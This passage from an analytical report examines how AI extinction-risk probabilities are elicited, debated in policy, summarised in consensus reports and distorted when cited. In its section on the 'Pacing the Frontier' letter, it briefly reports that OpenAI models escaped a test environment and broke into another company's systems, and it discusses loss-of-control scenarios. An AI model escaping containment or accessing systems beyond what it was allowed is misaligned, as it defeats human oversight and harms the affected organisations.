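The theory works only if everyone believes that careful people reach the same answer, but careful people disagree about AI risk. In the adversarial collaboration, the skeptics ended with a risk estimate of 0.12% and the concerned participants with one of 20%.

Suppose six people in a group put the risk at 0.1% and five put it at 20%. The median is 0.1%, but replacing one skeptic with a worried person would raise it to 20%. A forecaster who wants to match the median must guess how many people of each kind the organizers recruited, and research on AI will not help with that.

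The organizers could instead make each camp a group. A skeptic would then earn most by writing 20% and a worried person by writing 0.12%, so the payment would reward understanding the other side, which is useful if the aim is to clarify a disagreement. Karger and colleagues describe a similar proposal for policy toward China, in which the best forecasters would be those who could predict the forecasts of four schools of thought. But these answers would no longer show what the forecasters themselves believe, so the tournament asked for people's own beliefs in a separate question.

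According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the participants who best predicted others' views gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source of risk. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* lists this among the reasons to favor the superforecasters' figures, since people who predict others' views well may also be more accurate about the world.

A simpler explanation is that anyone with a high estimate of the risk from AI was far from both groups' medians. Suppose the true median is 1% and everyone guesses it by going halfway between their own view and the truth. Someone at 0.5% would guess 0.75% and miss by 0.25 percentage points. Someone at 25% would guess 13% and miss by 12 points. Both assume to the same degree that others think as they do, but the worried person looks worse at predicting others' views because their error is 48 times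 as large. This would also account for the tournament's finding that the strongest believers in AI risk overestimated others' long-run forecasts.

The two explanations imply different results on questions that have resolved. If low estimates of extinction risk came from better judgment in general, the people who gave them should also have done better on the 38 questions with known outcomes. They did not, although the test was small. For now, their skill at predicting other participants is little reason to prefer their lower estimates.

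Writing about existential risk in 2022, Karger and colleagues called predictions of other people's judgments a "silver-standard" measure, to be trusted only where it reduces noise or bias or helps to predict checkable outcomes. They suggested attaching a reciprocal question, which asks for such a prediction, to every long-run question so that forecasters get some feedback while they wait.

### Can extinction probabilities inform policy?

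In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor accept that reciprocal scoring worked in the settings where researchers tried it, but they doubt that it can work for AI. They also object to using any of the existing probabilities in public policy.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government that limits people's freedom owes them a justification, so a probability used in policy must come with reasons that could persuade a skeptic. They see three possible bases for such a probability. Insurers use past cases, but no past event resembles losing control of a superintelligent AI. Astronomers can combine thousands of observed small asteroid impacts with physics to estimate how often large ones occur, but no comparable theory exists for AI. That leaves personal judgment, which varies widely. In the tournament,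 a quarter of the AI experts put extinction caused by AI at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures too small to distinguish from zero on the organizers' chart. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' explanations and found the kind of speculation anyone might offer.

The blogger titotal argues in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that a trend line through deaths caused by AI so far would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but it would describe today's systems rather than the future ones people fear.

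Track records may not show which forecasters to trust about very unlikely events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a forecast below 1%. They calculate that, if the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to tell the two apart with the logarithmic score, and about a trillion with the Brier score.

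Those figures come from a setup in which only one question in a hundred concerns an event rarer than 1%, and the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck in which questions each one gets outweighs the difference in skill. If both answered the same questions, all about events with a true probability below 1%, roughly a thousand questions would be enough to tell them apart under either score. Someone who gives 1% to each of a thousand independent events that are really one-in-a-million chances expects ten of them to happen and will almost certainly see none. Exaggeration of small risks can therefore be detected, at least for ordinary rare events. This does not resolve Narayanan and Kapoor's doubt about whether a good record on floods and plane crashes is evidence of skill at forecasting AI risk.

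There are two objections to reciprocal scoring. First, it assumes that more effort brings forecasters closer to the truth, which is doubtful when there is little evidence to find. Second, it assumes that forecasters have no easier way to predict each other, but the tournament's published medians now provide one. A later panel could start from those figures, adjust them slightly and appear to agree. The calculation with a published figure of 1% shows how strong the incentive to do this could be, even for people who care about the truth.

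The Doom Debates podcast episode *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024) disputes the whole approach and accuses the two of misunderstanding Bayesian reasoning. This misses their main point, since they largely agree that one can assign probabilities to unique events and argue only that these particular probabilities lack support.

Hickman (2024), who worked for Metaculus at the time, makes a more practical argument in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*. Hickman argues that words such as "negligible", which Narayanan and Kapoor use, are also forecasts, only vaguer, and that probabilities let people record how their views change. Before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, news articles conflicted about whether it would, while the Metaculus community's forecast of an invasion rose from 34% in mid-December to 70% on February 11. This example is good evidence that forecasting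 works for events weeks away, but much weaker evidence that it works for events decades away.

Hickman also imagines a skeptic who puts the risk from AI at one in a million, gives a 1% chance to an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day, and would raise the risk estimate to one in a thousand if the attack happened. These numbers are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of reaching one in a thousand already implies a risk of at least one in 100,000, ten times the skeptic's estimate. Writing down the probabilities exposed the inconsistency, but the example also shows how easily people produce numbers that aren't based on any model.

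Narayanan and Kapoor reject restrictions on AI development as unnecessary and likely to increase the danger. Aryeh Englander, commenting on their essay in the newsletter AI Snake Oil, replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary either. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want to restrict people's freedom, which is a principle about government rather than a finding about risk.

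They recommend policies that help across a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. Whether the choice of estimate changes a decision depends on the policy's costs and benefits. Suppose a measure costs $10 billion and would reduce the chance of a $10 trillion disaster by a tenth. It pays for itself if the chance without it is above 1%, so someone who accepts the tournament experts' 3% would support it and someone who accepts the superforecasters' 0.38% would not. If the measure costs $1 billion, the threshold falls to 0.1% and both would support it.

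People burdened by a policy would still be entitled to an explanation, which a median forecast does not provide. Narayanan and Kapoor praise the tournament for publishing its forecasters' reasoning and think policymakers should ignore surveys that report only the combined numbers.

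## What do joint statements and consensus reports do with probabilities?

The AI risk documents with the most prominent backers contain few probabilities. The one-sentence 2023 statement on AI risk and the July 2026 open letter "Pacing the Frontier" give none. The International AI Safety Report, to which about 30 governments nominate advisers, gives probabilities for AI progress but describes the chance of losing control of AI only in words.

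### What the 2023 signers agreed to

The nonprofit Center for AI Safety published the 2023 statement, which begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and puts that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Signers accepted that the risk is above zero and that people can reduce it. The statement doesn't specify who should act, by when, or what they should give up to do so.

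A very small probability is enough to justify the word "priority". With about 8 billion people alive, a 0.1% chance of extinction means 8 million expected deaths, slightly more than the roughly 7 million that countries have reported from COVID-19. The 0.38% estimate from the 2022 tournament's superforecasters implies about 30 million, and a 20% estimate implies 1.6 billion. People with any of these estimates could sign for the same reason, so a signature sets only a loose lower limit on the signer's estimate.

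A missing signature is even weaker evidence of a person's forecast. Someone who puts the risk at 20% but thinks nothing can reduce it might refuse to sign, and an executive might refuse for commercial reasons. The launch announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, lists executives from Microsoft and Google among the signers and notes that no one from Meta signed.

The headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) described the risk of extinction from AI as "on Scale with Nuclear War". This went further than the statement itself, which compared the priority the risks should get, not their size. Someone might think nuclear war is much more likely to cause extinction and still sign, because governments already work hard to prevent nuclear war and do little about AI.

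The organizers kept the statement short on purpose. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quotes the preamble, in which they wrote that they hoped to "open up discussion" and that people can find it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks. Requiring a probability would have discouraged discussion, since each signer would have had to defend a figure.

### A letter about keeping an option open

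"Pacing the Frontier" appeared on July 28, 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Nolan (2026) reports that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed it, and Willison (2026) gives a count of 1,324 by August 2. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" the automation of AI research, but they did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

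The signers argue that AI companies could be close to automating AI research, which might speed up progress beyond people's ability to understand or control the systems. They say society may then need more time, but no company or country wants to slow down alone, and the tools for slowing down together do not exist. The uncertain steps are worded with "could" or "may", so someone who thinks the danger is unlikely can still accept the whole argument.

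The blogger thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* shows that the letter's signers disagree about what they expect to happen. Dean Ball of OpenAI doesn't know whether a slowdown will ever be necessary but thinks it would be negligent to have no plan for one. Leo Gao, also of OpenAI, thinks survival depends on a coordinated slowdown. A third OpenAI employee signed despite opposing any stop.

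A count of signatures is a poor substitute for a survey because it doesn't show how many of the employees who didn't sign disagreed, never saw the letter or preferred not to put their names to it. On the evening of July 28, the signers made up 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's, by one reader's count using LinkedIn headcounts. Half of those signatures came from Anthropic, whose chief executive had signed.

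Nate Soares objected to the letter's opening, which presents a much better future as possible but "not guaranteed". He thought this was a mild way to describe a field whose experts disagree over whether its chance of destroying civilization is 2–20% or above 90%. He also complained that "emerging risks" could mean either models breaking out of test environments now or machines replacing humanity later.

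thezvi agrees that the ambiguity is deliberate and defends it. A letter that called for a "stop" would have lost many signers, and he thinks this one goes about as far as it could without losing them. It also affected at least one forecast. Daniel Kokotajlo, who publishes probabilities for different ways the AI race could end, revised them largely because of the letter. So many signatures were evidence about how willing people are to coordinate, although they contained little new evidence about how dangerous AI is.

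### Agreeing on a measure without agreeing on the reasons

In a 1995 article, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein called this kind of consensus an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people support the same result without agreeing on the principle behind it. For example, people may want to protect endangered species because they feel a religious duty, hope for future medicines or value nature for itself. They can pass a law together as long as nobody insists on settling which reason is right.

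Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas applied the idea to AI policy in *Bridging the gap* (2021). They argued that researchers concerned with present harms such as discrimination could back many of the same policies as researchers concerned with the long-term dangers of very capable AI. They also argued that waiting for the two groups to resolve their differences would waste the time when policy is easiest to influence.

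People who disagree about the probability of an AI disaster might agree to build tools for slowing AI down and still disagree about using them. Suppose a slowdown would cost $100 billion and would prevent a $1 trillion loss if disaster were otherwise coming. It is worth the cost to anyone who puts the chance of disaster above 10%. Someone at 50% would slow down now. Someone at 1% would not, but might think there is a 5% chance that new evidence will raise their estimate to 20%, and that otherwise it will fall to zero. At 20%, a slowdown would prevent an expected loss of $200 billion, for a net gain of $100 billion. A 5% chance of that gain is worth $5 billion to this person today, so if the tools cost $1 billion, both people should want them.

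The agreement lasts until somebody proposes a date or a trigger for the slowdown. The signers' probabilities then matter, and the letter includes no way to reconcile them. Supporters of such agreements can reply that the tools will at least exist by then.

### Who writes the official reports, and who can object

Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out its rules. The chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, appoints the writers and makes the final decisions on content and wording. Each country at the summit nominates a member of an advisory panel, which comments on drafts. The chair tries to bring the panel to consensus and decides alone if that fails. Members who still disagree can have their views noted in a footnote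 or an appendix.

In the interim edition of the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), one of the 32 panel members, Ireland's nominee Ciarán Seoighe, used the right to record a differing view. He thought the tone was too negative and wanted more on human rights and the effects on society. The contents pages of the 2025 and 2026 editions list no section for differing views.

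Dissenting notes are a poor measure of disagreement. In the same interim edition, the contributors wrote that they still disagreed on several questions, "minor and major", but most had no need to file a dissent because the text already described both sides of the main disputes. A Delphi study with a consensus threshold would at least show how many panelists fell on each side.

Bengio kept companies out of the interim edition to avoid conflicts of interest, but later invited evidence from them because they drive much of the progress in AI. Eighteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, reviewed the 2026 edition.

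The governments that nominate advisers have also changed. The United States nominated a Commerce Department official for the first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025). Twenty-nine countries made nominations for *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), but the United States did not, and Bengio confirmed that it had declined to back the report. Official support can therefore shrink for reasons unrelated to the science, which is a weakness of asking governments to choose the advisers.

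The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members from 37 countries. The Secretary-General recommends them and the General Assembly appoints them, but they serve as individuals and control the content of their report. The *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) represents a "broad consensus", and its disclaimer adds that no member has to endorse every point. It doesn't specify how many must agree.

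The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), written before the panel existed, proposed giving more power to a separate advisory council. The council could have changed the report's wording by a two-thirds vote on each amendment. This was meant to win political support, but it would also have made the wording partly a political decision, which critics could have used against the findings.

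The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities came out of an April 2025 conference of more than 100 researchers, including some from American and Chinese institutions. They agreed on what to study, and grouped the problems under developing trustworthy systems, assessing their risks and controlling them after release. Agreeing on what to study requires even less shared belief about danger than the 2023 statement did, because researchers can want better tests whether they think AI is probably safe or probably fatal.

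These documents share contributors. Bengio signed the 2023 statement, chairs the International AI Safety Report, helped write the Singapore Consensus and is one of the UN panel's two chairs. At least four other members of the UN panel have written for, advised or reviewed the Safety Report. If all these documents describe a risk in similar terms, that is weaker evidence than the same finding from groups with no members in common.

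### Numbers for progress, words for loss of control

Bengio and colleagues do print some forecasts. They cite a small pilot study by the Forecasting Research Institute for METR, in which AI experts and superforecasters estimated the chance that AI progress will soon speed up enough to fit six years of advances into two. The median AI expert gave 20% and the median superforecaster 8%. By printing both figures, they could report the disagreement without taking a side.

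They also include four scenarios for AI in 2030 from the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries. In these, progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates until AI matches people at most mental work. The report calls all four plausible but gives no probabilities. A minister planning for 2030 would probably prepare differently for a 5% chance of the fastest scenario than for a 40% chance.

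The section on loss of control gives no probability. Bengio and colleagues write that some experts consider this outcome implausible, while others think it likely enough to deserve attention given its severity. This would be true whether 2% or 80% of experts were worried. Bengio and colleagues attribute the disagreement to different expectations about what AI will be able to do, how it will tend to behave and where people will use it. This resembles the search for cruxes in the adversarial collaboration, but it attaches no numbers to them.

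The report could have quoted a survey without endorsing its result, as it did with the pilot study. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, for example, hundreds of researchers were asked about loss of control. But there are also reasonable grounds for leaving such figures out, including the wording problems in that survey. Narayanan, a senior adviser to the report, and Kapoor, one of its writers, both oppose using these probabilities in policy. That doesn't show that they caused the omission, since the chair decides what goes in.

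The United Nations panel's executive summary gives figures for the number of people who use AI and for the American and Chinese shares of computing power. But the panel concludes only that the gap between AI's abilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes".

### How the climate panel turns words into probabilities

The best-studied official assessments come from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose practice the UK government drew on for the AI report's principles. Scientists write the IPCC's reports, and government delegates then approve the summary for policymakers line by line.

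Since 2010, IPCC guidance has asked the scientists who write its reports to use two scales, confidence and likelihood. Confidence runs from very low to very high and depends on how good the evidence is and how consistent it is. Likelihood terms stand for fixed ranges of probability, and the scientists normally use them only when their confidence is high. An AI report that followed this rule would probably not give loss of control a likelihood term, because the evidence is thin and the experts disagree.

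The table shows which terms would apply to AI risk estimates from surveys, panels and individuals if the writers used the terms anyway. The terms' ranges overlap, so each estimate appears beside the narrowest term that fits it.

| IPCC term | Probability | AI risk estimates in that range |
|---|---|---|
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | 0.38%, the superforecasters' median for extinction caused by AI by 2100 |
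| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 5%, the AI researchers' median for extinction or severe disempowerment |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 21.5%, the Delphi panel's mean for catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities by 2030 |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | 50.5%, the Harvard audience's mean before the talk |
| Likely | 66–100% | 70%, Marcus Williams's reported estimate for extinction within three years without regulation or a slowdown |

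Calibrated terms describe probability and leave out severity. An official finding that human extinction is "very unlikely" would sound reassuring, even though the term can cover a 5% risk, far higher than any regulator accepts from a nuclear plant. The lowest term covers both 0.38% and one in a million, a difference that could decide whether an expensive precaution is worthwhile. These terms are clearer than "some experts think", but numbers are clearer than either for extreme risks.

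### The sea-level case

Michael Oppenheimer, Brian O'Neill and colleagues argued in *The Limits of Consensus* (2007) that the search for agreement can hide the worst outcomes. Their main example was the IPCC's forecast of sea-level rise. In 2001 the panel projected a rise of 9 to 88 centimeters between 1990 and 2100. Its 2007 report gave 18 to 59 centimeters by the 2090s, measured from the end of the 20th century.

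The 2007 range left out any future rapid changes in how ice flows from Greenland and Antarctica into the sea, because scientists could not yet model them well enough to agree on a figure. It also covered slightly different dates. A reader comparing the two ranges without knowing this would naturally conclude that the worst case had become less bad. The summary did warn about the missing ice. It estimated that the ice could add 10 to 20 centimeters if the flow increased in step with temperature, and could not rule out a larger rise.

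Oppenheimer and his coauthors wanted the IPCC to give more weight to evidence that the models did not capture, and to show the full range of expert opinion. They inferred their case from reading reports, and nobody has tested it by comparing a group of scientists who had to agree with a group who did not. Even without pressure to agree, the scientists might have left the ice out because they had no good estimate. Either way, the printed range covered only the part of the problem they understood best.

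The IPCC later reported both. In 2021, it gave a likely sea level rise of 63 to 101 centimeters by 2100 under very high emissions, and added, with low confidence, that a rise approaching two meters could not be ruled out.

The AI report's wording on loss of control has moved in the other direction. In the 2025 edition, Bengio and his team described three groups of experts. The first thought loss of control implausible, the second thought it likely, and the third thought it had a modest chance but deserved attention because of its severity. The 2026 summary has only two groups, those who find it implausible and those who find it likely enough to deserve attention. The second group now covers both people who put the probability at 2% and people who put it at 80%. The change may be just an edit for length, and the section still mentions that some experts find human extinction plausible. But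 a government official who read only the summary would no longer learn that some experts think loss of control is likely.

### Why governments want agreed reports

The argument for these documents is that governments act on them. A minister who relies on a single forecaster has to defend that forecaster, while an agreed report spreads the responsibility over many experts, some of whom the minister's own government may have chosen. Members of the AI report's advisory panel are also supposed to promote its findings in their own countries, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* page on the panel. Line-by-line approval of IPCC summaries has a similar advantage, because a government that has accepted every sentence will find it awkward to reject the science later.

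The history of climate policy partly supports this. The IPCC published its first assessment in 1990, and governments adopted the UN climate convention two years later. The report was an important basis for the negotiations, but concern about the climate was already growing, and nobody knows what governments would have done with a less unified assessment.

There is less evidence about AI. One reader of thezvi's post, who sometimes talks to policymakers, commented that public letters are very useful because they give officials cover to act. Another expected the 2026 letter to fail because the US government does not want to hand decisions about AI to international bodies, and said that physicists' letters against nuclear weapons had little effect.

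Oppenheimer and his coauthors thought consensus had been valuable while governments still needed convincing that the climate was changing, but that by 2007 a full account of the uncertainty had become more important. AI may still be at that earlier stage, since the United States has stopped backing the main international assessment. But governments are already deciding which models companies may release and to whom, and for those decisions they need to know how bad the less likely outcomes could be.

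## What happens to the numbers when others cite them?

Few people read the study behind an AI risk estimate. Most see only a one-sentence summary in a news story, a talk or the introduction to another paper. Officials often rely on these summaries to learn how bad the less likely outcomes could be.

### The 272-expert study in the press

The figures in Saeri and colleagues' paper began to lose their qualifications before anyone else cited them. In a footnote, they warn that their percentages are beliefs and not calibrated frequencies. They add that 10% is only a reference level for comparing the 24 risks, and that small changes to the severity scale could move a risk across it. In their discussion, though, they write that many risk-governance frameworks would consider a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years intolerable. Their conclusion repeats that 18 risks exceed 10% but leaves out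 the assumption that nobody adds new safety measures.

The universities' publicity made the findings sound firmer. According to a heading on MIT's project page, 18 of 24 risk areas "carry" at least a 10% probability of catastrophe, and the words "experts judged" appear only in the line below. A heading in the MIT Sloan press release reads "Catastrophic risks from AI are far above standard tolerability thresholds", with no indication that this is opinion.

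Trade publications and companies then wrote their own summaries. Among them were PPC Land, a marketing news site, and Airia, a company that sells software for managing AI systems, which published the blog post *What 272 AI Experts Think You Should Be Worried About* (2026). The table shows which details six accounts kept from the original.

| Account | Five-year limit and $100 billion alternative | Warning that worried experts may have volunteered | Number who rated each risk | Are the figures calibrated? |
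|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| MIT's project page | Yes | No | No | Not mentioned |
| MIT Sloan | Yes | No | No | Not mentioned |
| Burnham | Yes | No | No | Not mentioned |
| Axios | Yes | No | No | Not mentioned |
| PPC Land | Yes | Yes | No | "Calibrated" |
| Airia | Yes | No | No | "Calibrated" |

The details that every account kept are in the paper's abstract, while those that most accounts left out are in a footnote, the methods and the limitations. A reader who hears that 272 experts judged the risk of false information, without hearing how many rated it, would not guess that only 71 did. The chance error in an average of 71 answers is about twice as large as in an average of 272.

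Two accounts called the results calibrated, although the footnote contrasts belief with calibrated frequencies. PPC Land described them as "calibrated expert beliefs" and contrasted them with actuarial tables. Airia called the study the closest thing its field has to a "calibrated expert consensus". The panel has no forecasting record that could show calibration, and Saeri and colleagues applied no consensus threshold to the severity ratings. Airia's post ends by inviting readers to request a demonstration, so it has a commercial reason to present the figures as authoritative. But PPC Land made the same mistake without a product of that kind to sell, and it listed the study's limits more fully than any of the other five accounts. Both writers may have taken "calibrated" to mean "careful".

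The remark about intolerable risk also became stronger as others repeated it. Saeri and colleagues wrote that under "many" frameworks such a risk would "likely" trigger mandatory mitigation. MIT's project page changed "many" to "most established" and dropped "likely". PPC Land wrote that US frameworks for dams and water systems legally require mitigation at 10%. Airia wrote that two frameworks treat 10% as intolerable, the international standard ISO 31000 and the US government's AI Risk Management Framework. Saeri and colleagues cite both, but only on how to set priorities, and neither framework sets a numerical limit.

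### From probabilities to headlines

News coverage misreported what the numbers measured. The headline of International Business Times' *Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks* (2026) continues "One In Five Think It Could Develop Dangerous Capabilities". The 21.5% behind it is the average probability given by the 120 panelists who rated this risk, not a share of scientists. The average would be the same if all 120 had answered 21.5%, and almost the same if 26 had been certain of a catastrophe and the other 94 had seen no chance of one. The panelists were also estimating the chance that dangerous capabilities lead to a catastrophe, not the chance that AI develops them.

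The same article took its definition of a catastrophe from Burnham, who wrote for MIT's business school that a catastrophe is harm that includes "the potential for" more than a million deaths. The severity scale required actual deaths, but International Business Times quoted Burnham's phrase as the study's own definition. Under that looser definition, a near miss with an engineered virus could count as a catastrophe, which makes the 21.5% less frightening.

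Other changes made the findings sound worse. Axios reported that even with mitigation the chances stayed above 10%. Only five of the 24 risks did, and competitive dynamics, one of the five risks that Axios listed, fell to 7%. Three days earlier, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) had introduced the figures with "The experts aren't hedging", although each panelist had hedged by spreading 100 points over five levels of harm. The column was otherwise careful, since it gave the results with and without mitigation and mentioned the $100 billion alternative. But it was about engineered pathogens, and the weapons figure it quoted also covers cyberattacks and purely financial losses.

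In September, another Axios article, *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026), included a chart of the study's top five risks. The chart kept the dates and the business-as-usual condition. However, a million deaths would be about one person in 8,000, so the study's catastrophe falls far short of the event in the headline. Scribner does tell readers that no scientific method can determine the odds of extinction, and that people mean different things by "doom".

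### Three percent according to whom?

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament produced separate estimates of the risk of extinction from AI for experts and superforecasters. The opening lines of Hadshar's summary, written with the Forecasting Research Institute, give a median of 3% by 2100 for 29 AI experts and 0.38% for about three times as many superforecasters.

In their introduction, Saeri and colleagues write that "forecasters" in the tournament put the risk at roughly 3%. The word is not strictly wrong, since everyone in the tournament made forecasts. But a reader will probably take it to mean either all the participants or people with a forecasting record, and the second group gave a figure about eight times lower. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, an Australian trade article about the Delphi study, attributes the figure to the tournament itself,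 which it says "put the chance" near 3%.

The context suggests that the Delphi team cited the 3% by mistake, not because it was more alarming. They use it as an example of a grave risk that people have judged relatively unlikely, and 0.38% would have supported that point better. Elsewhere in the paper, they write that experts often give much higher probabilities than superforecasters. They also give the tournament's estimates of an AI catastrophe by 2030 as a range from 0.01% (the superforecasters' median) to 0.35% (the AI experts' median).

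*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) uses the superforecasters' figure of 0.38% and labels it "Superforecasters". But the paper attaches the figure to an invented scenario called "Nothing Ever Changes", with component probabilities that fit the total. The superforecasters never gave those component probabilities, and many of them expected AI to change a great deal.

The organizers warned that their experts did not represent their fields. When the Forecasting Research Institute announced the results in 2023, a reader noted that this warning was in an appendix and predicted that most people would forget it. Neither the Delphi paper's introduction nor IDM's article mentions the warning.

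Even a correct label can mislead readers when different panels share it. In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute wrote that "experts" put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2030 at 0.3%. Three months earlier, MIT had published the Delphi panel's figure of 21.5%, also attributed to "experts". The panels and the events were different, but someone who heard both numbers on the radio would reasonably conclude that one must be wrong.

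### Half of AI researchers

The most repeated claim about expert opinion on AI risk is that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of human extinction. It comes from the 2022 AI Impacts survey, which 738 researchers answered. In March 2023 the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the technology critics Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin cited the survey in a New York Times essay that urged society to slow the deployment of AI. They wrote that half of the more than 700 researchers who took part gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment from future AI systems. Harris and Raskin also used the claim near the start of their widely watched talk *The A.I. Dilemma*.

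Only 162 people answered the question behind the claim. It asked about extinction or disempowerment caused by human inability to control AI, and the median answer was 10%. Another 149 people answered a broader question about extinction or disempowerment caused by AI advances, and their median was 5%. The essay mentioned disempowerment but not control, so it paired the broader question with the higher number. The talk mentioned control but not disempowerment.

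In April 2023 the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell pointed out in a newsletter that the figure rested on 162 answers. The correction was fair, but the small count is easy to misread. AI Impacts assigns its questions at random, so most of the other 576 respondents never saw this one. If the 162 were a random sample of all AI researchers, the share giving 10% or more would be uncertain by about eight percentage points either way, which would not overturn the claim. The larger problem is that only about 17% of the researchers invited responded to the survey.

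The figure was similar in the larger 2023 survey, at close to half for both the control question and the broader one, but it still describes only the people who answered.

Other writers have taken different numbers from the same surveys. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) reports a 5% median from 738 AI experts for an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, which is the 2022 result for another question. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives AI researchers' estimate of "extinction risk" within 100 years as 14.4%, citing Wikipedia. That number is the mean of 655 answers from 2023. The median was 5%, and the question also covered severe disempowerment.

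The most careful of these citations is in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, which the campaigner Nate Soares coauthored. The paper gives the exact wording of the 2023 question, the median, the mean and the number of people who answered. The researchers' figures were far below those of the audience at Soares's talk, so a campaigner who wanted only to alarm readers would have had good reason to leave them out.

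### Were the superforecasters "bullish"?

Organizers can lose details from their own work too. On February 23, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute published the fifth wave of LEAP, its expert panel, with a blog post summarizing the findings. One finding concerned ForecastBench, the institute's ongoing benchmark, which compares AI systems' forecasting with scores that superforecasters earned in 2024. The median superforecaster expected AI to beat the benchmark by 2028, the median expert by 2030, and the median member of the public by 2033. The blog post called superforecasters the "most bullish group" on automated forecasting.

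Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objected that the blog post said only that the milestone's significance was debated, while the full report explained why many forecasters thought it would mean little. It did not dispute the dates. Superforecasters had pointed out that the human scores are frozen in 2024, that many questions are about weather, sports and financial data, where AI has better access to information, and that the institute tests several AI systems every two weeks, so one of them would eventually beat the benchmark by luck.

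The objection is partly right. Someone can expect an early win because the test is easy for machines, whereas "bullish" suggests enthusiasm about their ability. But the blog post's claim was about who expected the earliest date, and that claim was correct. Good Judgment also quotes a superforecaster who, by contrast, thought beating the benchmark would be "brutally hard" for AI, but it doesn't say how many superforecasters held either view.

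Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters, so it has a commercial interest in their outperforming AI. The same post describes them as "almost 50% more accurate" than the best AI on one set of questions, where their error score was 0.40 and the AI's was 0.59. The AI's error was 48% larger than theirs, which means theirs was 32% smaller, a figure that sounds less impressive.

The Forecasting Research Institute also has interests. It runs ForecastBench, and in September 2026 it launched a dashboard on which AI models forecast catastrophic risks. The institute wrote that the best models were by then approaching superforecasters' accuracy. The dispute over the benchmark may therefore soon matter less than how AI performs on harder questions. Good Judgment's post praises the institute's openness about its methods but includes no reply from the institute.

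### Lost detail or a cause?

These errors could arise because any summary loses detail, or because people with a cause choose the figures that help them. Most of the errors lean toward alarm, but that doesn't show which explanation is right, because shortening alone can produce the same pattern. Definitions of catastrophe often join a terrible outcome to a milder or vaguer one with the word "or", such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. A writer with room for only one will usually keep the deaths, whatever they think about AI.

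People with no obvious motive also make these mistakes. The Forecasting Research Institute, whose own surveys depend on exact definitions, wrote in September 2026 that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had estimated a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades. Amodei had said at an Axios event a year earlier that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Scribner, in an article with a far more lurid headline, correctly described this as the chance of a catastrophic outcome.

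Selection is a better explanation where a writer had several accurate figures to choose from. The 2022 survey reported medians of 5% and 10%, and Harari, Harris and Raskin, who wanted AI companies to slow down, used the higher one. A mean of 14.4% and a median of 5% describe the same 655 answers, so someone who prints only the mean has made a choice, knowingly or not. The choice need not be dishonest, since a person who worries mainly about losing control of AI may sincerely think the question about control is the right one to quote.

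An advocate can pick the most striking figure, and people with no stake in the matter can then repeat it without the details a reader would need to check it.

These cases show that details disappeared and, in a few places, who dropped them. They don't show how often this happens, because people notice bad citations more than good ones. They also don't show that figures from consensus-seeking studies lose more information than figures from tournaments, since both kinds lost some. Someone could test this by drawing a random sample of the documents that cite each study and asking readers who don't know who wrote the documents to check which details were kept. If campaigners' citations were no worse than everyone else's, lost detail would be the better explanation.

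The Delphi study's five-year limit was in the abstract, and every account in the table repeated it. Its note on calibration was in a footnote, and no account repeated it intact. The next team could run a simpler experiment by putting its note on calibration in the abstract and counting how many articles repeat it.

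## Can one exercise serve both accuracy and agreement?

Organizers who want a forecast to be accurate and widely accepted have to plan for both goals when they decide what panelists see, when they talk and what they must agree on. Researchers have tested one such plan, the IDEA protocol, in which panelists discuss their estimates but don't have to agree.

### The IDEA protocol, step by step

The IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") grew out of requests from the Australian government for help with biosecurity decisions. In *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, Hemming, Burgman and colleagues advise recruiting a varied group of 10 to 20 people. Participants mainly need to understand the questions, because experience, publications and reputation are poor guides to good judgment.

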